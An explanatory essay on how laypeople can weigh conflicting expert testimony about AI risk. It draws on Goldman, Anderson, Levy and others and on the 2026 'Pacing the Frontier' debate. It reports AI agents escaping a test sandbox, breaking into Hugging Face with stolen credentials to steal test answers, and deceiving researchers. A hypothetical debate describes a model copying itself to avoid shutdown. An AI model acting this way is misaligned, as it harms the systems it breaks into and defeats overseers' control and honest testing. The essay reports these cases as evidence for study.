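# When the Public Should Defer to Insiders and When to Outsiders on AI Risk

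## Who are the insiders and outsiders in the dispute over AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, either because people misuse it or because it acts in ways its developers did not intend. The possible harms range from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction, and experts disagree most about the most extreme harms. Some of the scientists who invented the methods behind today's AI think it could wipe out humanity, while others who worked beside them think the idea is science fiction. Both sides want governments to act on their view, so voters and officials who have never trained an AI model have to decide whom to believe.

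In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the chance of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, and an extinction risk is the chance of one that kills everyone. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe but would leave more than seven billion alive. Researchers disagree about how large the share must be to count as a catastrophe, so estimates of catastrophic risk from different studies may not be comparable.

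### Why laypeople have to rely on somebody

To judge for themselves whether AI systems are becoming hard to control, people would need to understand how developers train the systems, read the experiments critically and ideally test the strongest models, some of which developers never release. Hardly anyone can do all of that. Philosophers use the word "novice" for someone who cannot assess a field's claims from their own knowledge. A Nobel laureate in medicine can be a novice about AI, and most AI researchers are novices about bioweapons.

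In October 2026, a political commentator ran into this problem while reading a report on AI by the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US government. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, the commentator writes that the report's proposals seemed sensible, but most of its footnotes led back to a small circle of authors, among them the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, whose values and reasoning the commentator already distrusted. Nobody else seemed a safer guide ("I don't know who the reliable narrators are"), but the commentator did not conclude that the danger was unreal.

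A novice who defers on AI risk lets another person's judgment replace their own or strongly move it. Deference comes in degrees. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a thousand, then raises it to one in fifty after hearing a scientist out. That person has deferred a good deal without adopting the scientist's whole view. A novice who refuses to defer is left with whatever impression films and headlines have made, so refusing is hardly neutral.

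### Four groups of people with something to say

Insiders, or builders, are people who develop frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) or work for a company that does, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The group includes a company's lawyers as well as its chief scientist.

Outside scientists have relevant research training and do not work for an AI developer. Many hold university posts or run non-profit organisations.

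Another group is specialists in other fields. They may never have trained a model, but they know about something that a claim of catastrophe depends on. Security researchers know how attackers break into computer networks and how defenders remove them. Economists study how quickly firms adopt new machines, and risk analysts study rare disasters. Several philosophers were writing about human extinction before most of today's AI companies existed.

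Generalist forecasters predict events across many subjects, from elections to epidemics, without specialist knowledge of each. Superforecasters are those who have placed at the top of forecasting tournaments. The generalists' advantage is a record of predictions scored for accuracy, which few people in the other groups have. They have tended to give lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than specialists do.

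Some people belong to several groups at once, and others move between them. Dawn Song signed this summer's best-known statement by AI employees as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that Song is also a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and has worked for years in computer security. Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports. Leaving made Coxon an outsider without changing what Coxon knew. "Insider" describes a person's job at a given date, so it is a rough guide to what they know and a somewhat better guide to whom they answer to.

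### Where the best-known people stood in December 2026

The dispute over AI risk has more than two sides, so the common picture of confident companies against worried academics no longer fits, if it ever did. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier from an earlier round of the argument, already described more than two camps, including one worried about distant dangers that sounded like science fiction and another worried about the chatbots and fake videos of the day. *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue's (2026) guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices.

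A break-in changed the argument in 2026. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during a cybersecurity test. They reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face had spotted and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been a leading advocate of faster development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and that the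 industry might have to pace itself.

On 28 July 2026, a week after that disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research itself, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories want "the option to buy time" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

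The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures a few days later. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division; and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

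The Decoder reviewed the signatories' comments and found little agreement beyond the shared text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would rather the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. A signature shows that someone wants such tools to exist, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is, and a list of signatures leaves out colleagues who read the statement and declined. Builders split on other questions too. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign a separate industry letter that summer about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

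**Amodei's two calls.** In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and said that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, so that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. Amodei's worry was that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. The plan had three steps:

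- outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to adopt at once
- common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay within hours, while critics suggested that it had as much to do with Anthropic's market position as with safety. Donald Trump called the concerns exaggerated.

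In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Unlike the more alarmed outsiders, he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, and he holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint has some force for novices, because they can do little with an assertion except decide whether to trust the person making it.

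**Alarmed scientists outside the companies.** Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an example he gave in September, in which someone tells an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one works out that the people who set the goal wanted a better world to live in. Hinton argues that developers currently build systems mainly to achieve whatever goal they are given, and that such systems may arrive at harmful subgoals without anyone intending harm. When asked in November whether AI might exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns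 an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Hinton thinks the companies' slowdown is better than nothing and wants independent evaluators to test models for the government, much as regulators test the safety of medicines.

Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany. Bengio doesn't fit neatly among the outsiders because LawZero builds AI, but it has no shareholders and isn't part of the commercial race.

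On 23 September, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions. Altman and Amodei also spoke to the Council, and two weeks later Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, called their speeches "very similar to mine". Bengio and the chief executives therefore held similar views of the danger, but they differed over what a person who believes in it should do. Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign and rejected the argument that American companies must develop the technology before China does. He also admitted in the essay that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, believing what allowed him to keep doing work he loved.

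Other outsiders want more than a slower pace. In *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, says the industry's plan does not go far enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

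Some outsiders share the distrust of the companies and put little weight on extinction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes things worse. He disagrees with Amodei about who should set the pace, given that Amodei's company is winning the race.

**Sceptics of catastrophe.** Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* lists all three as the "godfathers" of AI. LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction and calls Amodei deluded, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. A novice who looked for the most decorated scientist would therefore get two opposite answers. LeCun also builds AI. After years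 as Meta's chief AI scientist, he founded AMI Labs to pursue a different kind of AI. In Seoul in October, he argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and seize control, and that outside mathematics and software, present systems only repeat knowledge that people already had, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The second claim looks weak, because in September, as Ma mentions, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had helped discover an enzyme system with properties like those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

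The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are also sceptics. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They expected its effects to spread over decades because organisations change slowly, and they thought people could keep control of it using methods that work for other technologies. They wrote the essay before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it does not show what they think of that event.

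Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google's AI research staff, objects to debating whether AI will cause extinction because she thinks it draws attention away from harm that companies are already doing with AI, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Someone could agree with her and still not know how likely a catastrophe is.

Some builders are alarmed about AI risk and one is dismissive, and outsiders are also split between alarmed and unconvinced, so a novice cannot infer what people think from where they work.

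### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Much of the disagreement is about how far a piece of evidence should move a person's opinion, and there is a simple way to write that down. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance of being true for every nine of being false, which is a probability of 10 percent. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule for changing one's mind is a multiplication:

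new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a homeowner thinks the odds are 1 to 9 that the roof leaks, then finds a damp patch on the ceiling. Such patches appear in 60 percent of houses with a leaking roof and in 30 percent of houses with a sound one, where they come from condensation or old pipes. The patch is twice as likely if the roof leaks, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds rise to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent. The homeowner should take the leak more seriously but still think the roof is probably sound. If damp patches were equally common in both kinds of house, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

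The dispute over the Hugging Face break-in has the same form. In *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun attributes the rogue agents to leaky sandboxes. If he is right, the break-in was about as likely whether or not AI is on its way to escaping human control, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Amodei and Hinton think the agents' conduct once they were out, including the steps they took to deceive the researchers, is much more likely if control is failing. Both camps can accept every fact about the incident and still disagree about the odds that AI is escaping human control.

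An expert's word is also evidence of this kind. A warning or reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1 if the expert would have given it whatever the truth was. A novice therefore has to ask how much more likely the expert was to make a claim if it is true than if it is false, and money, secrecy and past accuracy all bear on the answer. The starting odds matter just as much. A listener who starts at 1 to 999 and hears testimony with a likelihood ratio of 2 ends at 2 to 999, or about 0.2 percent. Evidence of the same strength raised the homeowner's odds of 1 to 9 to a probability of 18 percent.

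## How can people judge experts whose claims they cannot check?

A novice seems unable to work out how much more likely an expert is to make a claim if it is true than if it is false, because that would mean checking the expert's reasoning. In papers published in 1985 and 1991, the philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson who relies on an expert does so blindly. Hardwig did not deny that laypeople learn things this way, and a patient who believes a competent doctor may well come to know what is wrong. But the patient lacks most of the facts the doctor reasons from, cannot judge how well those facts support the diagnosis, and has never heard the objections another doctor might raise.

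Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, accepted all of that but thought Hardwig too pessimistic. A patient who does not share the doctor's reasons for a diagnosis can still have other reasons to think they are good. If a stranger in the street announces a mathematical theorem, someone who recognises the stranger as a professor of mathematics has grounds to believe it, while someone who sees a nine-year-old has hardly any, even if neither listener could prove the theorem. Similarly, a driver resting with closed eyes might hear a man naming the make and colour of each passing car. If the driver looks up and sees that the man is blindfolded, the driver should stop believing him, even without knowing anything about cars.

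### Two experts and one listener

The task gets harder when two people who both seem qualified contradict each other. Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably trust one of them more than the other while remaining a novice, and he calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Scientists judging a colleague can start by checking how far the colleague agrees with their own opinions on the subject, but novices have no such opinions, or none they would rely on. They are more like jurors who did not see the crime but can still ask whether each witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. Goldman looked for similar questions to ask about scientists.

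The philosopher Alvin Goldman divides experts' claims into esoteric ones, which belong to the experts' subject and which a novice cannot check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can check either at once or later. A claim can be esoteric even when it is worded plainly. "AI will probably escape human control within ten years" contains no technical terms, but most people have no way to assess it. A claim that a company published the safety tests it had promised is exoteric, because anyone can check whether it did.

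Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments that each expert gives for their own view and against the rival's
- the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
- appraisals of the two experts by people able to judge them, including degrees and other credentials
- the interests and biases that might lie behind each expert's view
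- each expert's track record, meaning past claims compared with what turned out to be true.

Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they copied their views from one another. A financial interest can distort an honest person's opinion as well as tempt a dishonest person to lie. Arguments, credentials and track records raise a more basic problem, because it is unclear how a novice could evaluate them at all.

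### Reading an argument from the outside

Goldman uses the term "direct argumentative justification" for cases where a listener accepts a conclusion because they have good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that the premises support it. Novices can seldom do this, because they lack the specialist knowledge to assess most of the premises, and the opposing expert disputes them.

In indirect argumentative justification, a listener sees one expert handle a debate better than the other and infers that that expert knows more about the subject, because this best explains the better performance. People who know more are more often right, so that expert's view is more likely to be correct. The listener can reason like this without understanding much of what either expert said.

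Here, one expert handles a debate better than another only if she offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent presents and her opponent never offers one to hers. A novice can notice which objections went unanswered even without being able to judge the answers. Handling a debate better in this sense is a sign of expertise because someone who knows a field well has usually met the standard objections before, while someone with patchy knowledge will sooner or later face one they have never heard.

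Fluency is a much poorer sign. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth replies may suggest long familiarity with the subject, but well-coached witnesses and practised debaters reply smoothly too. Organisations choose good speakers to appear on television whether or not their position is correct. A polished performance is therefore about as likely when the speaker is wrong as when the speaker is right, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

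In *Experts*, Grundmann doubts that skill in debate is substantial evidence of expertise, even by Goldman's stricter measure. A quack can raise objections and answer questions as readily as a real expert. Counting only good objections and correct answers would solve this, but a listener would need expertise to identify them.

Grundmann describes a German talk show from January 2019 on which the chest specialist Dieter Köhler and the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wiechmann disagreed about whether nitrogen oxides from diesel engines harm people at levels near the legal limit. Köhler had argued in a paper with 113 co-signatories that if such levels were toxic, regular smokers would die within months, because they inhale far more. He was quick-witted, and his argument appealed to common sense. Wiechmann argued awkwardly and cited one study after another. Both men were professors, and the audience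 was left baffled. Grundmann says that checking Wikipedia would have helped. Wiechmann researched the toxic effects of nitrogen oxides, and most specialists shared his view, while Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on the gases.

The example is strong evidence against trusting fluency. It is weaker evidence against keeping track of unanswered objections, because nobody on a talk show has time to answer everything. A written exchange over several weeks would be a fairer test because it wouldn't put slow speakers at a disadvantage.

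### What a credential passes on

A degree, a professorship or a prize reflects what other experts thought of someone. Goldman assumes that examiners certify students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the examiners' judgment. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions valued credentials highly despite poor scientific evidence for their expertise.

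Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is a limited endorsement, because reviewers accept papers they find important and well argued, including some whose conclusions they reject.

Credentials are most useful for telling a specialist from an amateur. They tend to give little help in choosing whom to believe when eminent specialists disagree, as Hinton and Bengio do with LeCun about AI risk.

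### How an esoteric claim becomes checkable

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. But to score that record, the novice has to know which past answers were right, and a novice who could check them would hardly need the expert.

His solution is that a claim can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) at another. For example, suppose an astronomer predicts an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, people who knew no astronomy could only guess whether this was true. On the day, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to tell. If the sky darkens on schedule, people who know no astronomy can see that the prediction was right, even though they could not have made it themselves. After a run of such successes, they can infer that the astronomer has a method that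 works, even if they have no idea what it is. Similarly, a car owner who cannot diagnose an engine can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished.

A correct answer is stronger evidence of expertise when it is harder to guess. Suppose an expert answers nine in ten yes-or-no questions correctly, while a guesser gets half right. The expert is then 1.8 times as likely as the guesser to get one question right (a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5), and about 357 times as likely to get ten unrelated questions right (1.8 to the tenth power). Goldman points out that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers. If a doctor has to find the one medicine in 10,000 that will cure a patient, an expert who is right nine times in ten is 9,000 times as likely as a guesser to succeed on a single attempt (0.9 ÷ 0.0001).

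The arithmetic works only with a complete list of the person's predictions, because a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, which cancels out nearly three correct ones. Admirers who collect an expert's successes and forget the failures can make almost anyone look like an excellent forecaster.

A few verified track records can also support trust in many other people. If a specialist has shown that she knows her subject, the students she trained probably know a good deal of it too, and her opinion of other specialists is worth having. Credentials get much of their value from track records that somebody once checked.

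Goldman admits that novices will only occasionally have the track records they need to judge experts. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate an expert witness. Grundmann adds that history, mathematics and philosophy make few predictions, and that scientists confirm many of theirs in laboratories, where outsiders could not interpret the results. AI risk is a mixed case. Outsiders will be able to check a claim about what AI models can do by 2028 when that year comes, but nobody could ever confirm a claim that AI will kill everyone, because nobody would be left alive to do it.

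### What someone can find out with a web search

Voters in democracies are asked to approve policies based on science that few of them understand. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, therefore asked what a person with a high-school education and a web browser could find out about people who make scientific claims. Her criteria overlap considerably with Goldman's, but she gives more weight to how experts behave towards their critics.

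She ranks people by expertise in eight levels. The lowest are laypeople, followed by people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the statistics, and scientists with a doctorate in the field itself. The top three levels are active researchers, researchers whose findings other specialists build on, and leaders of the field. The weight of a person's testimony rises steeply over these three levels.

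It is easier to show that an expert is dishonest than to show that they are honest. Anderson's warning signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations taken out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

She also asks whether experts respond to criticism, which she calls epistemic responsibility. Scientists fail this test if they hide their data for no good reason, take their ideas to the press before their colleagues have examined them, or keep repeating a claim that someone has publicly refuted without replying to the refutation. She calls this last failure dialogic irrationality, and a novice can recognize it without knowing the subject. In her example, a denier of evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with shrinking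 hind limbs and nostrils that move to the top of the head. The denier says again that there are no transitional fossils. If the denier had said instead that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, the claim would have been false but would still have responded to the evidence.

Finally, laypeople can look for a consensus among the experts who pass these tests. Anderson advises them to accept it despite a handful of dissenters. Until one exists, she thinks they do best to suspend judgment.

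She tried the criteria on climate change, using only Wikipedia and the first results of a Google search. She found the Oregon Petition, which had 31,072 signatures from people said to reject the scientific consensus. Only 3,697 of them claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher. The same check would be useful for the AI employees' statement of July 2026, but outsiders cannot place its anonymous signatories on the ladder.

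People who have the right information may still use it badly. Anderson reports an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science. When the authors called global warming a high risk, 89 percent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted them as trustworthy experts, compared with 23 percent of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When authors with the same credentials called the risk low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second accepted them. People apparently judged the credentials in light of the conclusion.

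Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, object that Goldman assumes novices are competent and unbiased. They compare his list with Hugo Mercier's review of the evidence on how people judge what others tell them. People do consider whether a source had access to the facts, has been right before and agrees with the majority, much as Goldman recommends. But they also compare a message with what they already believe, and some groups systematically depart from good practice. A novice on AI risk who finds one side's credentials much more impressive should perhaps check whether they also wanted that side to be right.

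### An imagined debate between a builder and a sceptic

Suppose a television channel invites two guests to discuss AI. The chief scientist of an AI company thinks the next models may escape human control, and a professor of computer science thinks this is very unlikely.

The builder says that in the company's tests a model copied itself to another machine to avoid being shut down. The professor replies that the model was merely obeying, because the testers had told it to reach its goal at any cost. The builder answers that the team removed that instruction and the model still copied itself in some of the runs. The professor changes the subject, then ten minutes later repeats that the model was merely obeying. When the professor asks to see the test records, the builder refuses, citing security. Viewers can look up one old prediction from each of them, and both were wrong. The professor wrote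 that language models would never solve an open problem in mathematics, and the builder said that most office workers would have lost their jobs by now.

By Goldman's criteria, the viewers have little direct justification for either view, since they cannot inspect the tests. They have a little indirect justification for believing the builder about the experiment, because the professor did not rebut one of the builder's answers. The two have about equal credentials, and each has one past failure, neither on the question at issue. The builder's salary and shares are a reason for caution, although they do not show in which direction the builder would err.

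The repeated claim counts more heavily against the professor under Anderson's criteria, because it is a case of dialogic irrationality. The builder might also be marked down for refusing to share data, but Anderson condemns secrecy only when there is no good reason for it, and viewers cannot tell whether security is a good reason here. Her ladder fits this debate badly because its upper rungs depend on published research, and a company may keep its most important results to itself. The professor could therefore rank above the builder despite having seen much less of the technology. There is no consensus on the general question, so Anderson's advice would be to suspend judgment on it.

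Viewers can still estimate how much the professor's silence should change their minds. Suppose people who are right leave a rebuttal unanswered in one debate out of five, through nerves or lack of time, and people who are wrong do so in two out of five. The professor's silence is then twice as likely if the builder is right (a likelihood ratio of 2). A viewer who gave even odds that the model was doing more than obeying should now put the probability at about 67 percent. This is a modest change of opinion about one experiment, and the viewer's opinion about the fate of humanity should change much less.

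### Should laypeople give up trying to choose?

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that philosophers should stop looking for a solution of this kind. He accepts that the criteria are good and that people already use them, but he objects that novices lack the expertise to use them reliably in a stubborn dispute. A prepared debater will seem more convincing than a genuine expert who debates badly. Judging whether scientists have relied on one another too much requires knowing how much reliance is normal in their subfield. Both sides can usually produce someone with impressive credentials. For example, the campaign against climate science recruited Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

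The objection also applies to track records. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about how much good and harm the COVID lockdowns did, so a novice can hardly judge how good their advice was. Levy argues that where a track record is easy to judge, people have already used it to settle the dispute, so the disputes that remain are the ones in which track records did not help.

Levy compares the novice to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgment on a field outside their own. If a physicist is unreliable when judging virology, someone with no scientific training is unlikely to do better when judging between two virologists. Levy thinks people use criteria such as credentials to extend trust they already have. Those who trust universities and the main newspapers go on to trust the scientists these institutions endorse, while those who distrust them check credentials with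 institutions they prefer. The two groups may be equally careful and differ only in whom they trusted to begin with.

Grundmann offers part of an answer, although he was not replying to Levy. He suggests that laypeople start by trusting science as an institution, because they can know roughly how it selects its members: it requires training, allows open competition and rewards critical thinking. They can then follow the consensus of those members, and withdraw their trust if they learn that the institution has broken its own rules, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Levy could fairly object that this is still trust, but trust with conditions for withdrawal is less blind than the kind Hardwig described. The approach is hard to apply to AI risk because the experts have reached no consensus, and many of those who know the newest systems work under company secrecy instead of open scientific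 competition.

Levy's argument about track records is also less convincing for AI than for climate change. In a dispute that has gone on for decades, the easy tests have probably already been done, whereas new predictions about what AI models can do can be checked every few months. Levy himself says he has little hope of understanding how a language model works but can easily tell whether ChatGPT is working. His objection is most serious for a novice who wants a final verdict. Someone who only wants to know whether a piece of testimony deserves a likelihood ratio of 1 or 2 needs much less expertise, though probably more than Goldman hoped.

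When cities grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed ways of vouching for goods. Levy proposes similar arrangements for information, so that the signs of expertise people already rely on go more often to those who deserve them.

### How good track records can mislead

Even perfect records can mislead a community. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. Everyone can see how well everyone else has predicted the tosses so far, as measured by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A scientist who gives heads a 30 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.49 (0.7 squared) if the coin lands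 heads and 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it lands tails.

In one version the scientists rank their colleagues by these records but form their beliefs from their own tosses alone. Over 100 rounds, the best-regarded scientists turn out to be the ones with the most accurate beliefs. In the other version each scientist also takes account of what the top-ranked colleagues think:

new belief = (1 − *c*) × average belief of the chosen colleagues + *c* × belief from one's own toss

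Each scientist has their own value of *c*, which ranges from 0 for someone who only copies colleagues to 1 for someone who ignores them entirely.

Averaged over 600 runs, copying the colleagues with the best scores made the group less accurate and made a scientist's standing a much poorer guide to the accuracy of their beliefs. In the first rounds, some scientists score well by luck. Others adopt their opinions, errors included, and soon the whole group believes nearly the same thing. Further coin tosses then do little to separate the good scientists from the lucky ones, because a scientist who puts the chance of heads at 70 percent and one who puts it at 72 percent earn almost identical scores.

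Huang tried two remedies. Making half of the scientists choose their colleagues at random helped somewhat, but making everyone wait until the 51st round before listening to anyone helped far more. A similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gives a better result, which Huang thinks is partly because learning is slower, leaving a long period of exploration before anyone settles on whom to consult.

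In the model, scientists judge one another, whereas a member of the public who reads a track record does not change what the scientists believe. The danger for a novice is being misled by reputation. If a researcher became famous for one early success and colleagues then adopted the researcher's views, their respect adds little evidence beyond that success. Long track records are safer to rely on than short ones, and predictions that someone made before hearing famous researchers' views are especially valuable.

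### Subjects in which only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* considers subjects where outsiders cannot judge experts by their track records at all. In some fields, outsiders can see success for themselves. Anyone can tell whether an axe-thrower hits the target, and people trust aeronautical engineers because aircraft rarely fall out of the sky. But in fields like number theory, most people could not tell a proof from machine-generated nonsense.

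Outsiders who cannot test a field may still be able to judge it through a related field that they can test. Few people can judge particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if outsiders can test neither it nor any subject linked to it. He thinks morality and art are the most likely examples. He calls subjects that are nearly as isolated "cognitive swamps", and suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

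Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful even in fields where it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Some philosophers disagree, because they think only people who need no advice could recognise a good adviser. But most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts, Nguyen replies. Someone with reasonable moral judgment can notice that a friend sees certain things sooner or explains them better, and can sensibly rely on that friend in hard cases. However, these fields have no independent test that would expose a bad choice of adviser. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for moral guidance, for example, will probably choose an adviser who makes matters worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, in which people's errors lead them to bad experts who then strengthen those errors, even when the people are neither lazy nor malicious.

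Outsiders can judge skill at building AI, because anyone can see whether a model writes working software. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check. Reactors are evidence for particle physics because they would fail if the physics were badly wrong. A chatbot would work just as well if its makers were badly wrong about human extinction, so its success is poor evidence for their views on extinction. How much risk a society should accept is partly a moral question, and Anderson points out that scientists have no special expertise on value judgments.

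Many laypeople know some part of the argument well. A network administrator can judge what a builder says about stolen passwords, and a biologist can judge a claim about engineered viruses. If a builder or sceptic is careful on the points a listener can check, the listener has some reason to trust them on the rest. People who rely on general opinions about AI instead are more exposed to Nguyen's trap, because they will judge the sceptics by whether they already fear AI or think the danger is hype. Predictions with a date attached can help, since they can show that an adviser was wrong even when the listener wanted to believe them.

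## When does agreement among many experts count as evidence?

A novice who cannot judge the arguments about AI can still count the experts on each side, using the signatures campaigners collect and the surveys pollsters run. How strong this evidence is depends on how the experts came to agree. Agreement among a hundred people who each investigated the question is much stronger evidence than agreement among a hundred people when only one investigated and the rest took that person's word for it.

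Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing that a thousand followers share it. Similarly, a rumour is no more credible the fourth time someone hears it if all four people got it from the same place. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show that an expert's agreement can also add no evidence, even when the expert has some credibility of their own.

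### What a second expert adds

Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim, and a novice has estimated the likelihood ratio of X's opinion. Then a second expert, Y, turns out to believe the claim too. By the rules of probability, the ratio for the two opinions together is:

ratio for X and Y = ratio for X × (chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

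If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether X is right or wrong. The part in brackets is then 1 ÷ 1, so Y's opinion adds no evidence to X's, even though Y is exactly as reliable as X.

This can happen even if Y doesn't follow X blindly. Suppose Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The part in brackets is then 0.8 ÷ 0.8, still 1. Goldman calls someone like Y a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false.

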